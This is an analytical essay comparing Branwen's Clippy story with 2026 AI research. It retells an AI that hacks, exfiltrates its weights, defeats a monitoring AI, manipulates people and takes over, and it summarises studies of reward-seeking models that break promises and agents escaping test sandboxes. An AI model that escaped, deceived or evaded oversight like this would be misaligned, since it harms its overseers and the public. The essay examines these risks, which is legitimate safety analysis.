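*Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes a much larger test, from astronomy. On 26 April 2016, Heller posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook as a pretend radio message from aliens. That is a little under half the length of one grid in Yudkowsky's story. The number is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, a clue that the bits form seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The pages contained a frame to mark their size, a count from 0 to 756, the first 757 prime numbers, and four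 images, one of them an alien's selfie. Heller asked six questions about the aliens, such as how tall they are and how long they live.

The first solutions arrived the next day. By the deadline of 3 June, Heller had received 66 correct ones, about half of them from people who had no help from online discussions. So ordinary volunteers can find the page layout in a couple of million bits quite quickly, which makes the opening of Yudkowsky's story more believable.

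But Heller designed his message to be understood, and he acknowledges that a truly blind test is impossible when the sender and the solvers come from the same planet. The solvers also already knew the physics they needed, whereas Yudkowsky's superintelligence has to infer unknown laws from a message. To work out that the alien was 2.45 m tall, the solvers had to recognise a unit of length built from the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant.

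### Models that have only read old books

A more direct test would be to see whether a mind that has never heard of general relativity can come up with it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and checking whether it could discover the theory as Einstein did by 1915. Several teams have tried something similar, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough"), a newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*.

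Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. According to 张, the model gave one very good answer, that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, imitating the language of old physics books without capturing how the phenomena were related.

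Hla's models are small, so their failures are weak evidence about what a much larger model could do with the same books. The one in the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* has 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and can process about 1,500 words at a time. Success would also be hard to interpret. According to the card, another version of the base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and the pre-1900 version was made partly to avoid that problem.

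Everyone who tries this has trouble with dates. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, and describes such models as "contamination-free by construction". But 张 reports that the team's 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly, and that old documents often come with wrong dates or scanning errors.

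This model couldn't settle Hassabis's question in any case, because relativity was already famous by 1930. Levine and colleagues' results are still relevant to learning from small amounts of data, because models with no knowledge of digital computers could write some correct Python programs after seeing a few examples. Python appeared about sixty years after the models' cutoff.

Even a perfect version of Hassabis's test would be far easier than Yudkowsky's. A model that had read everything up to 1911 would already know about electromagnetism, special relativity, Mercury's orbit and Riemann's geometry. If it reached general relativity, that would support Yudkowsky's broader view that humans are slow to use the evidence they have, but it wouldn't show that three frames of an apple are enough.

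Some researchers think that current language models would fail the test however large they were. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little experimental data to find general relativity by looking for patterns, and couldn't have deduced it either, because he didn't yet have its axioms. He had to leap to a new explanation, which philosophers call abduction. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly prove theorems from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with those assumptions.

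This argument is awkward for both sides of the apple dispute. If Zahavy is right about the history, then one of the greatest theories in physics did come from surprisingly little new data, as Yudkowsky says. But Zahavy also denies that discovery is a search for the shortest program that fits the observations, which is more or less what Solomonoff induction does. He may be underestimating how much Einstein had to work with. The older theories Einstein wanted to reconcile already summed up centuries of experiments, and looking for one simple theory that fits all of them is still a kind of compression.

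The claim that models can't invent new concepts also looks less certain than it did in January 2026. In May, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told reporters that the disproof was a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, although it also relied on ideas already in the literature.

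Mullainathan also worked on the experiment that comes closest to watching an apple fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether a model that predicts sequences well has also learned the structure behind them. They were inspired by Kepler, whose predictions of planetary motion later led to Newton's laws. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newtonian mechanics. They found that the model did learn something, but it came up with different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong.

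A great deal of clean, relevant data was not enough here, which suggests that evidence shouldn't be measured only in bits. The result is weaker evidence about a Bayesian superintelligence, because this model learned to predict orbits and nothing pushed it to find one short law that covered all of them. Mullainathan suggests judging AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain, as well as by how accurately the systems predict.

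## What happens in the Clippy story?

The humans in "That Alien Message" want to escape because people in their position probably would. In the Clippy story, Gwern Branwen starts with random code that has no motive, so he has to show how the AI, HQU, acquires one over about a night.

### One night

In the first section, "1 Second", a researcher at a company called MoogleBook is annoyed with a reviewer of his latest paper. The reviewer wants more tests, for instance with larger batches (the sets of examples a model learns from before each adjustment), because a few of the old runs scored strangely high. The researcher doesn't see why anyone would worry about that. He starts another run and goes out to bars in San Francisco.

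This world has already had one AI scare, the FluttershAI incident. Under an agreement called the Taipei Entente, developers must now report any run above 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4.3 × 10^24 calculations. The researcher stays under the limit because reporting a run requires a month's notice and an ethics board, which would make him miss his deadline. The narrator remarks that the limit doesn't count the computing used to prepare HQU's training data.

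HQU is a program that evolves other programs. It runs random code in many simulated games and keeps changing it in ways that raise the reward, until the code has reinvented neural networks and methods for training them. It applies what it learns in one task to the next. During "1 Hour" it trains on text, websites, programming and contests with other agents, and learns that taking control of the environment is a good general way to solve problems. It also makes a small improvement that helps all the later ones. The narrator offers half a dozen guesses about what this improvement was, including a hardware fault, without choosing one.

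By 3 a.m. HQU has found a new way to solve a whole class of tasks. This appears as a small bump in the logs, but nobody is awake to see it. The model now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. In the narrator's words, "HQU now has an I." It works out that it is in training and that its reward is a piece of software, much like the software it already knows how to manipulate. The larger batches the reviewer requested helped make this possible by keeping the training stable.

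Then HQU reads the old web page about Clippy. MoogleBook had filtered the training text for politically sensitive terms, but "paperclip" wasn't on the list. The page describes an AI that behaves well at first and later turns on its makers. To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU has to infer Clippy's circumstances, which look just like its own. It assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy. HQU knows that the page is fiction, but also that people write fiction about real things.

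Such a small probability matters because, in a later session, HQU imagines Clippy winning. Clippy seizes the computers that hold its reward, sets the reward much higher, and takes over the world so that nobody can ever interrupt it. Let *p* be the probability that HQU is Clippy, *R* the reward for a successful takeover, and *r* the reward for ordinary good behaviour. If we ignore the cost of failure, acting like Clippy has the higher expected reward whenever *pR* > *r*. If *p* is 0.001%, *R* only has to be more than 100,000 times *r*, and HQU's estimate of *R* is astronomical. Pascal's wager has the same structure, with an infinite reward in heaven outweighing any doubt about whether God exists.

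HQU's choices begin to drift towards things Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. It then counts those choices as evidence. Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × (chance that Clippy would do this ÷ chance that another AI would).

The probability reaches 0.1% and is rising by "1 log odds" per hour. If Branwen means natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every hour, and HQU would reach an even chance in about seven hours.

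HQU's training tasks involve live websites, and one site is so badly built that HQU can break into the machine that runs it. HQU asks itself "What Would Clippy Do?" Clippy would break in, while a safe AI would not. If Clippy is a million times more likely to do it, one break-in changes the odds that HQU is Clippy from 999 to 1 against to about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

HQU makes its belief that it is Clippy true by acting on it, even though creating the evidence that it then reasons from seems like cheating. Nobody built a Clippy, so HQU has no existing fact to discover, unlike a doctor diagnosing a disease. An AI that escapes and does everything Clippy would do is as much Clippy as anything could be.

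The model copies all 50 terabytes of itself out without setting off an alarm. Its training episode ends with a reward of zero, which would have surprised an auditor, but MoogleBook doesn't employ one. The researcher wakes briefly in the night, worried about typos in his bibliography, and goes back to sleep.

### One week

Clippy now decides to move fast, which the narrator calls the biggest mistake of its existence. Nobody has noticed the escape, so it would do best to hide for years or decades. But Clippy doesn't know whether anyone has noticed, and there is only one copy, which a single shutdown would destroy.

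On Friday, Clippy finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency, creates coins out of nothing and sells them. The designers had planted the flaw so they could rob their customers, but Clippy exploits it first. By the time traders work out on Saturday what happened, Clippy is renting cloud computers with the money and using synthetic faces on video calls with the providers' sales staff. On Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour.

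Most of the new computing power goes into search, which here means trying many possible plans before choosing one. Branwen measures the benefit in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. Each tenfold increase in computing adds about 200 points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 75%. By the standard formula, the chance of beating an opponent rated *d* points lower is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Clippy's hundredfold increase, worth 400 points, would raise an even chance to about 91%.

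Clippy briefly considers earning money honestly but finds it too slow, so it looks for a flaw in widely used software instead. By the end of Sunday it is running on about a billion devices. Its computing power has now grown more than 10,000-fold, which by the same formula would raise a 50% chance to 99%.

On Monday, Clippy starts targeting people. Its copies discredit the security researchers who have started to examine the strange new software, forging posts convincing enough to get them fired. Clippy then draws everyone else who spends a lot of time online into a personal quarrel or a custom ideology. A copy that writes one reply a second can keep 3,600 people busy if each waits an hour for an answer. Clippy also practises on imitations of presidents, which it trains on everything they have ever written online.

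Other copies train in simulations, about a billion at once, and together gain 31.7 years of experience every second. This total comes from many simulations running in parallel and doesn't mean that any one copy thinks faster.

Clippy has one serious opponent, a government AI called LevAIthan that is roughly a hundred times the size of the HQU run. Its builders divided it into many sub-models, each less capable than a human, and made them communicate only in readable language or code. They occasionally replace a sub-model with a person or a frozen older model, so that any hidden messages would get lost. This is the most advanced alignment work in the story, but it makes LevAIthan slow, because the system has to wait for people.

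LevAIthan notices odd patterns in markets and social media, spends most of Monday working out what they mean, and advises its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The managers who read this aren't authorised to push buttons but can check for false alarms, so they run the whole analysis again. During the second run, Clippy, which has been studying its rival, sends bomb threats and hijacked drones. The laboratory's own emergency devices then cut LevAIthan off from power and the outside world.

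On Tuesday Clippy takes over a secret supercomputer, whose memory falls just below the Taipei reporting limit, and uses most of its other machines to train a much larger successor. On Wednesday a few people realise what is happening. On Thursday they start to shut down parts of the Internet, which mostly takes companies that obey the rules offline. The narrator then reports that "Humanity crashes offline" and, after that, "Clippy2 comes online."

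By Friday, Clippy2 matches the best humans at almost everything. Branwen calculates that Clippy has used about 1,000 times as much computing as the largest earlier AI run, and concludes that humanity's share of all computing for such runs has dropped to 10%. He understates the drop, because by the formula he gives one paragraph earlier the share should be 0.1%.

The killing takes up little of the story. Branwen mentions tiny machines that turn humans into "gray goo", then lists things people aren't supposed to do, from plugging in flash drives they find in a parking lot to launching missiles on a false alarm. Branwen means the list to imply that there has been a nuclear war. In the LessWrong comments, Branwen complained that readers keep missing both the war and some engineered plagues. This is understandable, because the text never describes either directly.

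"1 Month" gives one of the few other hints, when the "remaining" nuclear missiles take off all over the Earth. Clippy's computers are now safe from humans, but it can't be completely sure that the rest of the universe is empty. It presumably uses the missiles to leave the planet. The next headings, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have nothing under them and are followed by "The End?"

### How Branwen tells it

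The story's headings run from one second to one century, but most of the text falls under "1 Day" and "1 Week". At the start, the narrator describes a researcher's paperwork. By the end of the week, a single day contains the arrival of superhuman AI, a global recession and the end of civilisation. Some headings have no text, which fits this pattern because nobody is left after the first month.

The researcher appears mainly in bracketed asides and never finds out what he has started. On Sunday his savings go to zero because Clippy has robbed the cryptocurrency he keeps them in, but a big conference accepts his paper, and he calls it a mixed day. On Monday he is too busy to work because he thinks people online are being stupid about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal, though even his husband thinks they may have a point. Clippy presumably started the quarrel. The researcher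 isn't mentioned again. He is lazy about rules and a bit vain, but the plot doesn't depend on him being any worse than many people with a deadline, and he isn't.

The model's name also changes without any announcement. It is called HQU throughout its early training. When it first looks for a way out, the narrator asks in passing "or is it Clippy?", then goes back to HQU for a few more sentences. From the break-in onwards, the narrator always calls it Clippy, or "Clippæ", a mock-Latin plural, once there are many. The reader and the model both come to accept the new name by seeing what the model does. One LessWrong reader called the shift "delightfully chilling".

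Nearly every paragraph contains a joke. The name MoogleBook combines Google and Facebook, and the opening lines quote a badly translated video game. Branwen has sharpened at least one joke since publication. In the earlier opening, still on LessWrong, the reviewer worries about a few runs with "anomalously high performance values". The version on Branwen's own site instead uses "gain of function", a virology term that people mostly know from the argument over experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

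The flippant tone keeps a rather technical story moving and makes the end more unpleasant than a solemn tone would. But one reader found it distracting, and readers who are used to skipping over jokes can easily miss that a nuclear war happens.

### What kind of mind is it?

Clippy kills people because they might switch off its computers, not because it hates them. HQU understands that people would call its plan cheating, but the narrator explains that it "just doesn't care. The reward is the reward." He compares it to a small child or a dog that will pretend to care about anything as long as there are treats.

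HQU borrows Clippy's name and strategy from a web page, but its goal is still the reward it was trained on, and nobody in the story makes a paperclip. This departs from the stock example, in which the AI's goal is to make paperclips.

The AI takes the same gamble each time, acting on a possibility it can't rule out because the potential reward is so large. HQU acts on a 0.001% chance that it is Clippy, Clippy rushes because it might have been noticed, and the missiles take off because the universe might not be empty. The narrator explains the last two in almost the same words, saying that Clippy can't be "100.00% sure" and that the rewards are enormous or astronomical. This reasoning would seem obsessive in a person, but it is how a mind that only maximises expected reward ordinarily decides anything.

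Any personality it has comes from the writers it has learned to imitate, and the narrator says that HQU "contains multitudes". Clippy's fear of getting caught may be the best example, because it copies a well-known Internet joke in which an angry commenter pretends to be an elite soldier. Clippy imagines its makers contacting spies across the USA and tracing its IP address before unleashing a storm on the "pathetic thing" it calls its life. This greatly overestimates its makers, who are asleep.

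Branwen doesn't keep this strangeness up. The copies "pity" their predecessor and are "particularly pleased" with the supercomputer. They also never disagree, although there are a billion of them with different jobs. Yudkowsky's humans were just as implausibly united. The copies' shared reward is a somewhat better reason for unity than Yudkowsky gives, but Branwen never discusses whether it would be enough.

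Just after the gray goo passage, the narrator insists that Clippy2 doesn't really think and is only a vast pile of numbers. According to the narrator, it has no true self-awareness, so it "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", and its actions are no more real than simulated rain is wet. The narrator adds "The deaths, however, are real" in brackets at the end of that paragraph.

One reader asked whether this was mockery or Branwen's actual opinion. Branwen replied that he was making fun of people who say that AI is "just" something or can never "really" do something. His serious point was that these words matter to AI safety only if they identify something an AI will never be able to do. If a system can run a fleet of drones without being conscious, its lack of consciousness won't protect anyone from the drones. The reader accepted this but said consciousness still matters to how we should treat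 powerful AIs, including whether to give them rights.

Both seem right, but the passage lumps together two kinds of claim. Whether Clippy has inner experience makes no difference to the plot, but a machine without an accurate model of cause and effect would probably fail at most of what Clippy does. A sceptic who says that neural networks lack such a model is making a testable claim about ability, which the joke doesn't answer.

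### Why he wrote it

Under the title, Branwen says he hopes to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning". The critic Viktor Shklovsky introduced defamiliarization in 1917. He thought that people stop noticing what they see every day, and art can make them notice it again by presenting it as strange. One of his examples was a Tolstoy story told by a horse, to whom human customs make little sense.

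In Branwen's story, habits that seem harmless to machine learning researchers become steps towards the end of the world. They include leaving a run unattended overnight, training a model on whatever text the Internet provides, and giving it live websites to practise on. The story was written for readers who knew these habits well, and it is probably less effective for those who don't know terms such as "batch".

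The hyperlinks serve the same purpose. Many technical phrases link to a real paper or event. Soon after publication, Branwen asked LessWrong readers whether he should print the story twice, first without links and then with them. He wanted people to dismiss the first version as invented jargon and then find out how much of it they could look up. Another user guessed that ten people would skim for every one who read the story twice.

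Branwen's solution was a "reader mode" that hides the links until the reader reaches the end of the page, when they all appear at once. The first readers could see the links from the start, and one reported "mild existential terror" at how many there were. *Clippy²*, a short forum post recommending the story, says you can read it in under half an hour but would probably need weeks to follow all the links.

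The same post says that the story assumes no software or computing power beyond what already exists. This goes further than Branwen, who promises only "known sorts" of effects and whose future includes some things that 2022 lacked. The narrator says that researchers "these days" have proper continual learning, which lets a large network learn one task after another without forgetting, and he contrasts this with the wasteful methods of the 2020s. The plot depends on continual learning, because otherwise HQU would forget that it might be Clippy as soon as the next task began.

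## How sound was the technology in the Clippy story?

Gwern Branwen promised to use only effects that researchers already knew about, so readers could check the Clippy story against the literature, and several LessWrong users did. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, they had little else to check it against. As of December 2026, HQU can be compared with real systems, and some of those arguments look rather different.

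### How is HQU supposed to work?

The outermost part of HQU is an evolutionary search that produces programs as "binary blobs", or raw machine code. Among other things, these programs reinvent gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Gradient descent calculates how each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) should change to reduce the error, then moves them all slightly in that direction. HQU therefore has one kind of learning inside another, and it later adds a third, a rule that updates the weights in the middle of a task.

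The LessWrong user nostalgebraist couldn't combine all this into one design. He asked what the process that produces programs would have left to do if HQU is a single program that remembers many tasks. He also couldn't tell whether the outermost loop used evolution or gradient descent. If it used evolution, he didn't see why engineers in 20XX would pick such a crude method when most of the field's progress had come from finding ways to use gradient descent.

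His hardest question was why simpler models hadn't already taken over. Evolution needs an enormous number of trials, and in this design each trial may contain a learner that builds its own picture of the world. If a company can run that many learners, simpler models should already be extremely capable.

The story has no good answer to that, but it does answer one of his smaller questions, whether HQU loses its picture of the world at the end of every run. The narrator explains that researchers copy the final weights into the next episode.

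nostalgebraist also asked about the "critical batch size", roughly the point beyond which adding examples to a batch stops helping much. The idea comes from gradient descent, where each example gives a noisy estimate of the best direction and averaging many of them reduces the noise. He wasn't sure that evolution had an equivalent. Some evolutionary methods do, because they estimate a direction by averaging over many random variations. He thought the point made no difference to the plot, but it makes some. The larger batches that the reviewer asked for are Branwen's main explanation for how such a small model gets so far.

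He was also puzzled by "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the rule behind them. HQU's breakthrough is an example of grokking, but the plot would work just as well with any sudden gain in ability.

Nostalgebraist's most useful question was whether anything after the first day needed this exotic design, or whether a very large GPT would be enough. The exotic parts now look unnecessary. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) how developers pretrain today's models and then train them with reinforcement learning. HQU's training includes both methods, and they seem to have been the parts that mattered.

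A smaller dispute concerned MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games without being told the rules. Branwen writes that HQU learns "implicit tree search à la MuZero". Tree search means working through possible moves, the replies to those moves, and so on. A commenter called LGS objected that MuZero's designers had written the search into the program, so MuZero was no evidence that a network could learn to search on its own.

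nostalgebraist took Branwen's side on this one. MuZero's network looks at a position and suggests moves. The hand-written search then uses the network to look ahead and usually finds something better, and training adjusts the network to suggest what the search chose. After many rounds of this, the network has learned to imitate the result of a search in a single pass, and it might do so partly by searching internally. MuZero does play better with the explicit search on top, but that only shows that one pass of the network is worse than many.

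LGS accepted that a network might learn a little search, but doubted that this explained much of MuZero's strength. A network that beat humans at Go with no search on top would have changed LGS's mind. That test wouldn't really settle the question, since a network could win through pattern recognition alone, and one that searched a little could still lose. Looking inside the network is more direct, and in 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned in a similar way. They found that, in a set of difficult puzzles, its network had stored information about the best move two turns later. Branwen's phrase went further than the evidence available in 2022, but it was about right for at least one network of this type.

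### Why would a model want more reward?

HQU decides to act like Clippy because it predicts an enormous reward for taking over. One reader in Branwen's LessWrong thread asked why it would make sense to compare rewards across tasks, since each task has its own scoring rule and one rule might just multiply everything by a million. The reader also asked why a model would want reward at all, when training only strengthens whatever it has just done. This second question is close to Alex Turner's argument.

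The first question has become sharper since then. In one common method for training language models, published in 2024, the model answers the same question several times, and the training process scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose one answer out of 16 earns a huge reward *R* and the other 15 earn nothing. The rewarded answer's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however large *R* is. Training would therefore reinforce taking over the world no more strongly than getting a sum right when the other 15 answers were wrong.

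HQU, however, only predicts its astronomical reward. It chooses actions by comparing predictions from a built-in estimator, so the size of the reward does affect its choices. The motive therefore makes sense for HQU, even if it wouldn't for a model that never makes such comparisons.

A commenter, jbash, wondered why HQU needed the world at all. If it can edit its own reward, it could set the number to infinity once and have nothing left to gain. Charlie Steiner, another user, suggested that HQU might predict rewards in a number format that can't represent infinity. jbash pointed out that the standard format for decimals can. With ordinary whole numbers, a total that gets too large may wrap round and become negative, so an AI maximising its reward would have to keep the total below that limit.

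Someone else noticed a worse problem. If every plan has some chance of leading to infinite reward, then every plan has infinite expected reward, and HQU has no reason to prefer taking over the world to sitting still. The story works only if its possible reward is huge but finite.

*it looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a line-by-line critique on LessWrong, argues that neither humans nor sperm whales can work out their own reward function, let alone hack it, and that there is no reason why HQU should. A commenter replied that brains can't easily rearrange their neurons, while a digital mind could change itself much more easily. HQU also only has to realise that a program calculates its reward as a number and that somebody could change that program. It doesn't need to understand the reward in detail.

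Four years later, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provided some evidence. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that aims for a high score from its grader usually behaves the same way as one that aims to do the job properly.

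To test whether a model was seeking reward, the researchers took two copies of it and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. A copy that does whatever its grader supposedly prefers is seeking reward.

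The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late version and about 2 for the early one.

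The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents, so learning that its grader favoured finishing the job didn't make it noticeably more dishonest. It did become far more honest when it learned that the grader favoured honesty. This is still a problem, because it suggests that the model's good behaviour depended on who was grading it.

Højmark and colleagues found that, on average, the same upward trend appeared over the run when the choice was only about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

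In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji made the same measurement on Olmo 3, a thoroughly documented open model, and didn't find the effect. This kind of training therefore doesn't always produce it. However, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. HQU, which trains on almost everything, would be a good candidate for reward seeking.

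Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. His example is a well-known boat-racing AI that went round in circles collecting points. The boat hacked its reward but couldn't seek it, because it had no concept of reward. HQU both hacks and seeks reward, so an example of a model cheating on a test supports only part of the story.

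Training can produce a model that cares about what its grader rewards, which partly answers the reader's second question. But HQU also wants to seize the reward process and keep it running forever. Højmark and colleagues say a reward-seeker might try to seize that process in the extreme case, but they didn't observe this in these tests.

Branwen never explains what Clippy maximises after it escapes. It leaves behind the MoogleBook computers that were calculating its reward, and the episode ends with a score of zero. Presumably it goes on maximising the reward estimate in its own weights.

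### Could a small run overtake the largest?

The Taipei Entente's reporting limit in the story is 50,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the limit is

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union's AI Act uses the same kind of threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it gives the developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

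| | Operations | Multiple of the story's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei Entente reporting limit | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Minimum for FluttershAI, the story's earlier scare | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 2.3 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models (Kaplan) | 10²⁶ | 23 |
| LevAIthan, if HQU ran just under the limit | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 100 |

The numbers are surprisingly sensible for a comic story from 2022. Branwen's law is a little stricter than the real one, and his largest model is about as large as you might expect from a very large run in the mid-2020s. The hardware is plausible too. To reach the limit in one day, each of the researcher's 4,096 chips would have to sustain about 12 petaflops. Google's seventh-generation chip, announced in 2025, peaks at 4.6 petaflops in a low-precision format, and the story's chips are from the tenth generation.

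The story is less plausible in how capable it makes a model as small as HQU. Its experts expect a model to discover itself as an agent only once models are at least 100 times larger than the largest so far. HQU is about a hundredth the size of LevAIthan, so it does this at about one ten-thousandth of the forecast size, which the story attributes to larger batches and "a bit of luck".

According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than bigger training runs to the recent growth in AI ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous training might soon fit on clusters that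 nobody monitors. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

A fixed limit on computing catches fewer powerful models as algorithms improve, because developers need less computing to build them. Branwen anticipated this problem, and his narrator mocks the question of "whether it still takes 75k petaflop-days" to build another FluttershAI. The EU's law at least counts the computing that developers use to generate synthetic training data, which the Taipei limit leaves out.

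But Kaplan's figures don't show that a single lucky run can put a model far ahead of its rivals. Better algorithms can let a small new model match a large old one, but rivals usually improve as well. HQU uses roughly the same ideas as other models, yet it gains its advantage overnight. Nothing in Anthropic's figures suggests a 10,000-fold jump, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

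HQU's jump is also nearly invisible, because the researcher's graphs average over so many tasks. This is realistic. If one kind of problem makes up 0.1% of the data and the model's error on it halves, the average error falls by only about 0.05%. The point matters more now than in 2022. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan is keen to work on shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit, and he notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. If a model suddenly discovered its own reward during that stage, its pretraining loss would stay the same.

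The successor, Clippy2, needs even more generous assumptions. It uses about 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest earlier run, and Branwen predicts that it will reach the irreducible limit of its text data, where no model could predict any better. In 2020 Kaplan and others estimated that loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, 1,000 times more computing power cuts the loss by about 29%, which isn't obviously enough to reach any limit. Later estimates were somewhat more favourable. Branwen knew about such estimates, so he has Clippy discover a much better scaling law first. This may be possible, but the decisive step then relies on an effect nobody had observed.

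### Finding flaws and getting out

Clippy breaks out through one badly built website and later gets into a billion devices through a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. *it looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* argues that both events rest on the same mistake. In a world where a general model can find such flaws, thousands of specialised models would have found them earlier, and somebody would have already fixed or exploited the easy ones.

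Two commenters disputed this. One, who knew the security industry, replied angrily that whole companies find serious flaws and sell them to governments, which have strong reasons to keep them secret. This commenter added that attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. The other questioned whether specialised models would gain such abilities before general ones, since GPT-2, a general model that only predicted text, had beaten specialised models on many language tasks. But the second commenter agreed that it was a little implausible for one engineer to train something like Clippy in a world without many specialised rivals.

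The events of 2026 favour the commenters. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during internal security tests, although *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) notes that people disagree about whether this shows dangerous models or careless testing. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July, when OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of its usual restrictions, one of its agents left a supposedly isolated test through a previously unknown flaw and got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

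So general models can find new flaws and escape the environments where their developers meant to confine them. These agents were trying to do well on a test of hacking skills, a much smaller goal than Clippy's.

Branwen makes the physical part of the escape too easy. To move its 50 terabytes (4 × 10¹⁴ bits) to a neglected website in the five hours while the researcher sleeps, HQU would need a steady connection of about 22 gigabits per second. That is conceivable between two data centres, but someone would probably notice that much traffic.

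The same critique extends its argument about competition to persuasion. The author argues that if anyone could use the Internet to control people's minds, the largest advertising companies would have done it by now. The author also argues that people who grow up online learn to protect themselves. Commenters suggested that an AI could bias what people see on search engines and social media and let them persuade themselves. Neither side had much evidence. The story also requires much more than ordinary propaganda, because Clippy keeps nearly everyone who spends a lot of time online occupied within a day or so.

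The author also thinks competition would protect us more generally, because millions of AIs would keep each other in check. One reader replied that rival AIs might still agree to take power from humans, much as competing companies in one country cooperate on national defence. Branwen's story doesn't address this question, because nearly every AI in it is a copy of Clippy.

### A billion scattered computers

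The cryptography researcher who disputed how Clippy gets its first money had also written programs for a supercomputer. He thought it absurd that HQU could move to a scattered network of machines and come within a factor of 100,000 of its original performance.

One of his two reasons for this figure was that custom chips often beat general ones by about that much, as in Bitcoin mining. Branwen's reply, which seems right, was that the GPUs and TPUs used for AI already are the custom chips. If something 10,000 times better existed, nobody would train models on ordinary Nvidia cards.

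The other reason was delay. A signal can travel between machines inside a supercomputer in under 100 nanoseconds, but between clouds it takes tens of milliseconds, at least 100,000 times as long. Branwen answered that much of the work doesn't involve waiting, because Clippy's copies can play through simulated situations separately and report the results later. Volunteers had already trained a strong Go program, Leela Zero, this way on their home computers. For a small language model, he estimated that training on volunteers' machines would cost about five times as much as on a normal cluster.

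They were talking about different things. Delay greatly reduces serial speed, the speed of a single chain of thought, but has much less effect on parallel scale, the number of chains that can run at once. If a home computer can hold 8 gigabytes of a model, HQU's 50 terabytes need 6,250 computers. If each word of its thoughts has to pass through all of them in turn, with a delay of 20 milliseconds each time, HQU produces about one word every two minutes, which is too slow to outwit anybody in a week.

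Branwen gives Clippy a way round this. Its compressed copies are 1% of the original's size and only 1% less capable. Each copy would run on about 63 home computers and produce only one word every 1.3 seconds, so a billion computers could run about 16 million copies. The plan depends almost entirely on whether a model can be compressed that much while losing so little ability.

Training Clippy2 on these machines is harder. A standard approximation for the number of updates that a training run needs is

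*S* = *S*ₘᵢₙ × (1 + *B*꜀ ÷ *B*),

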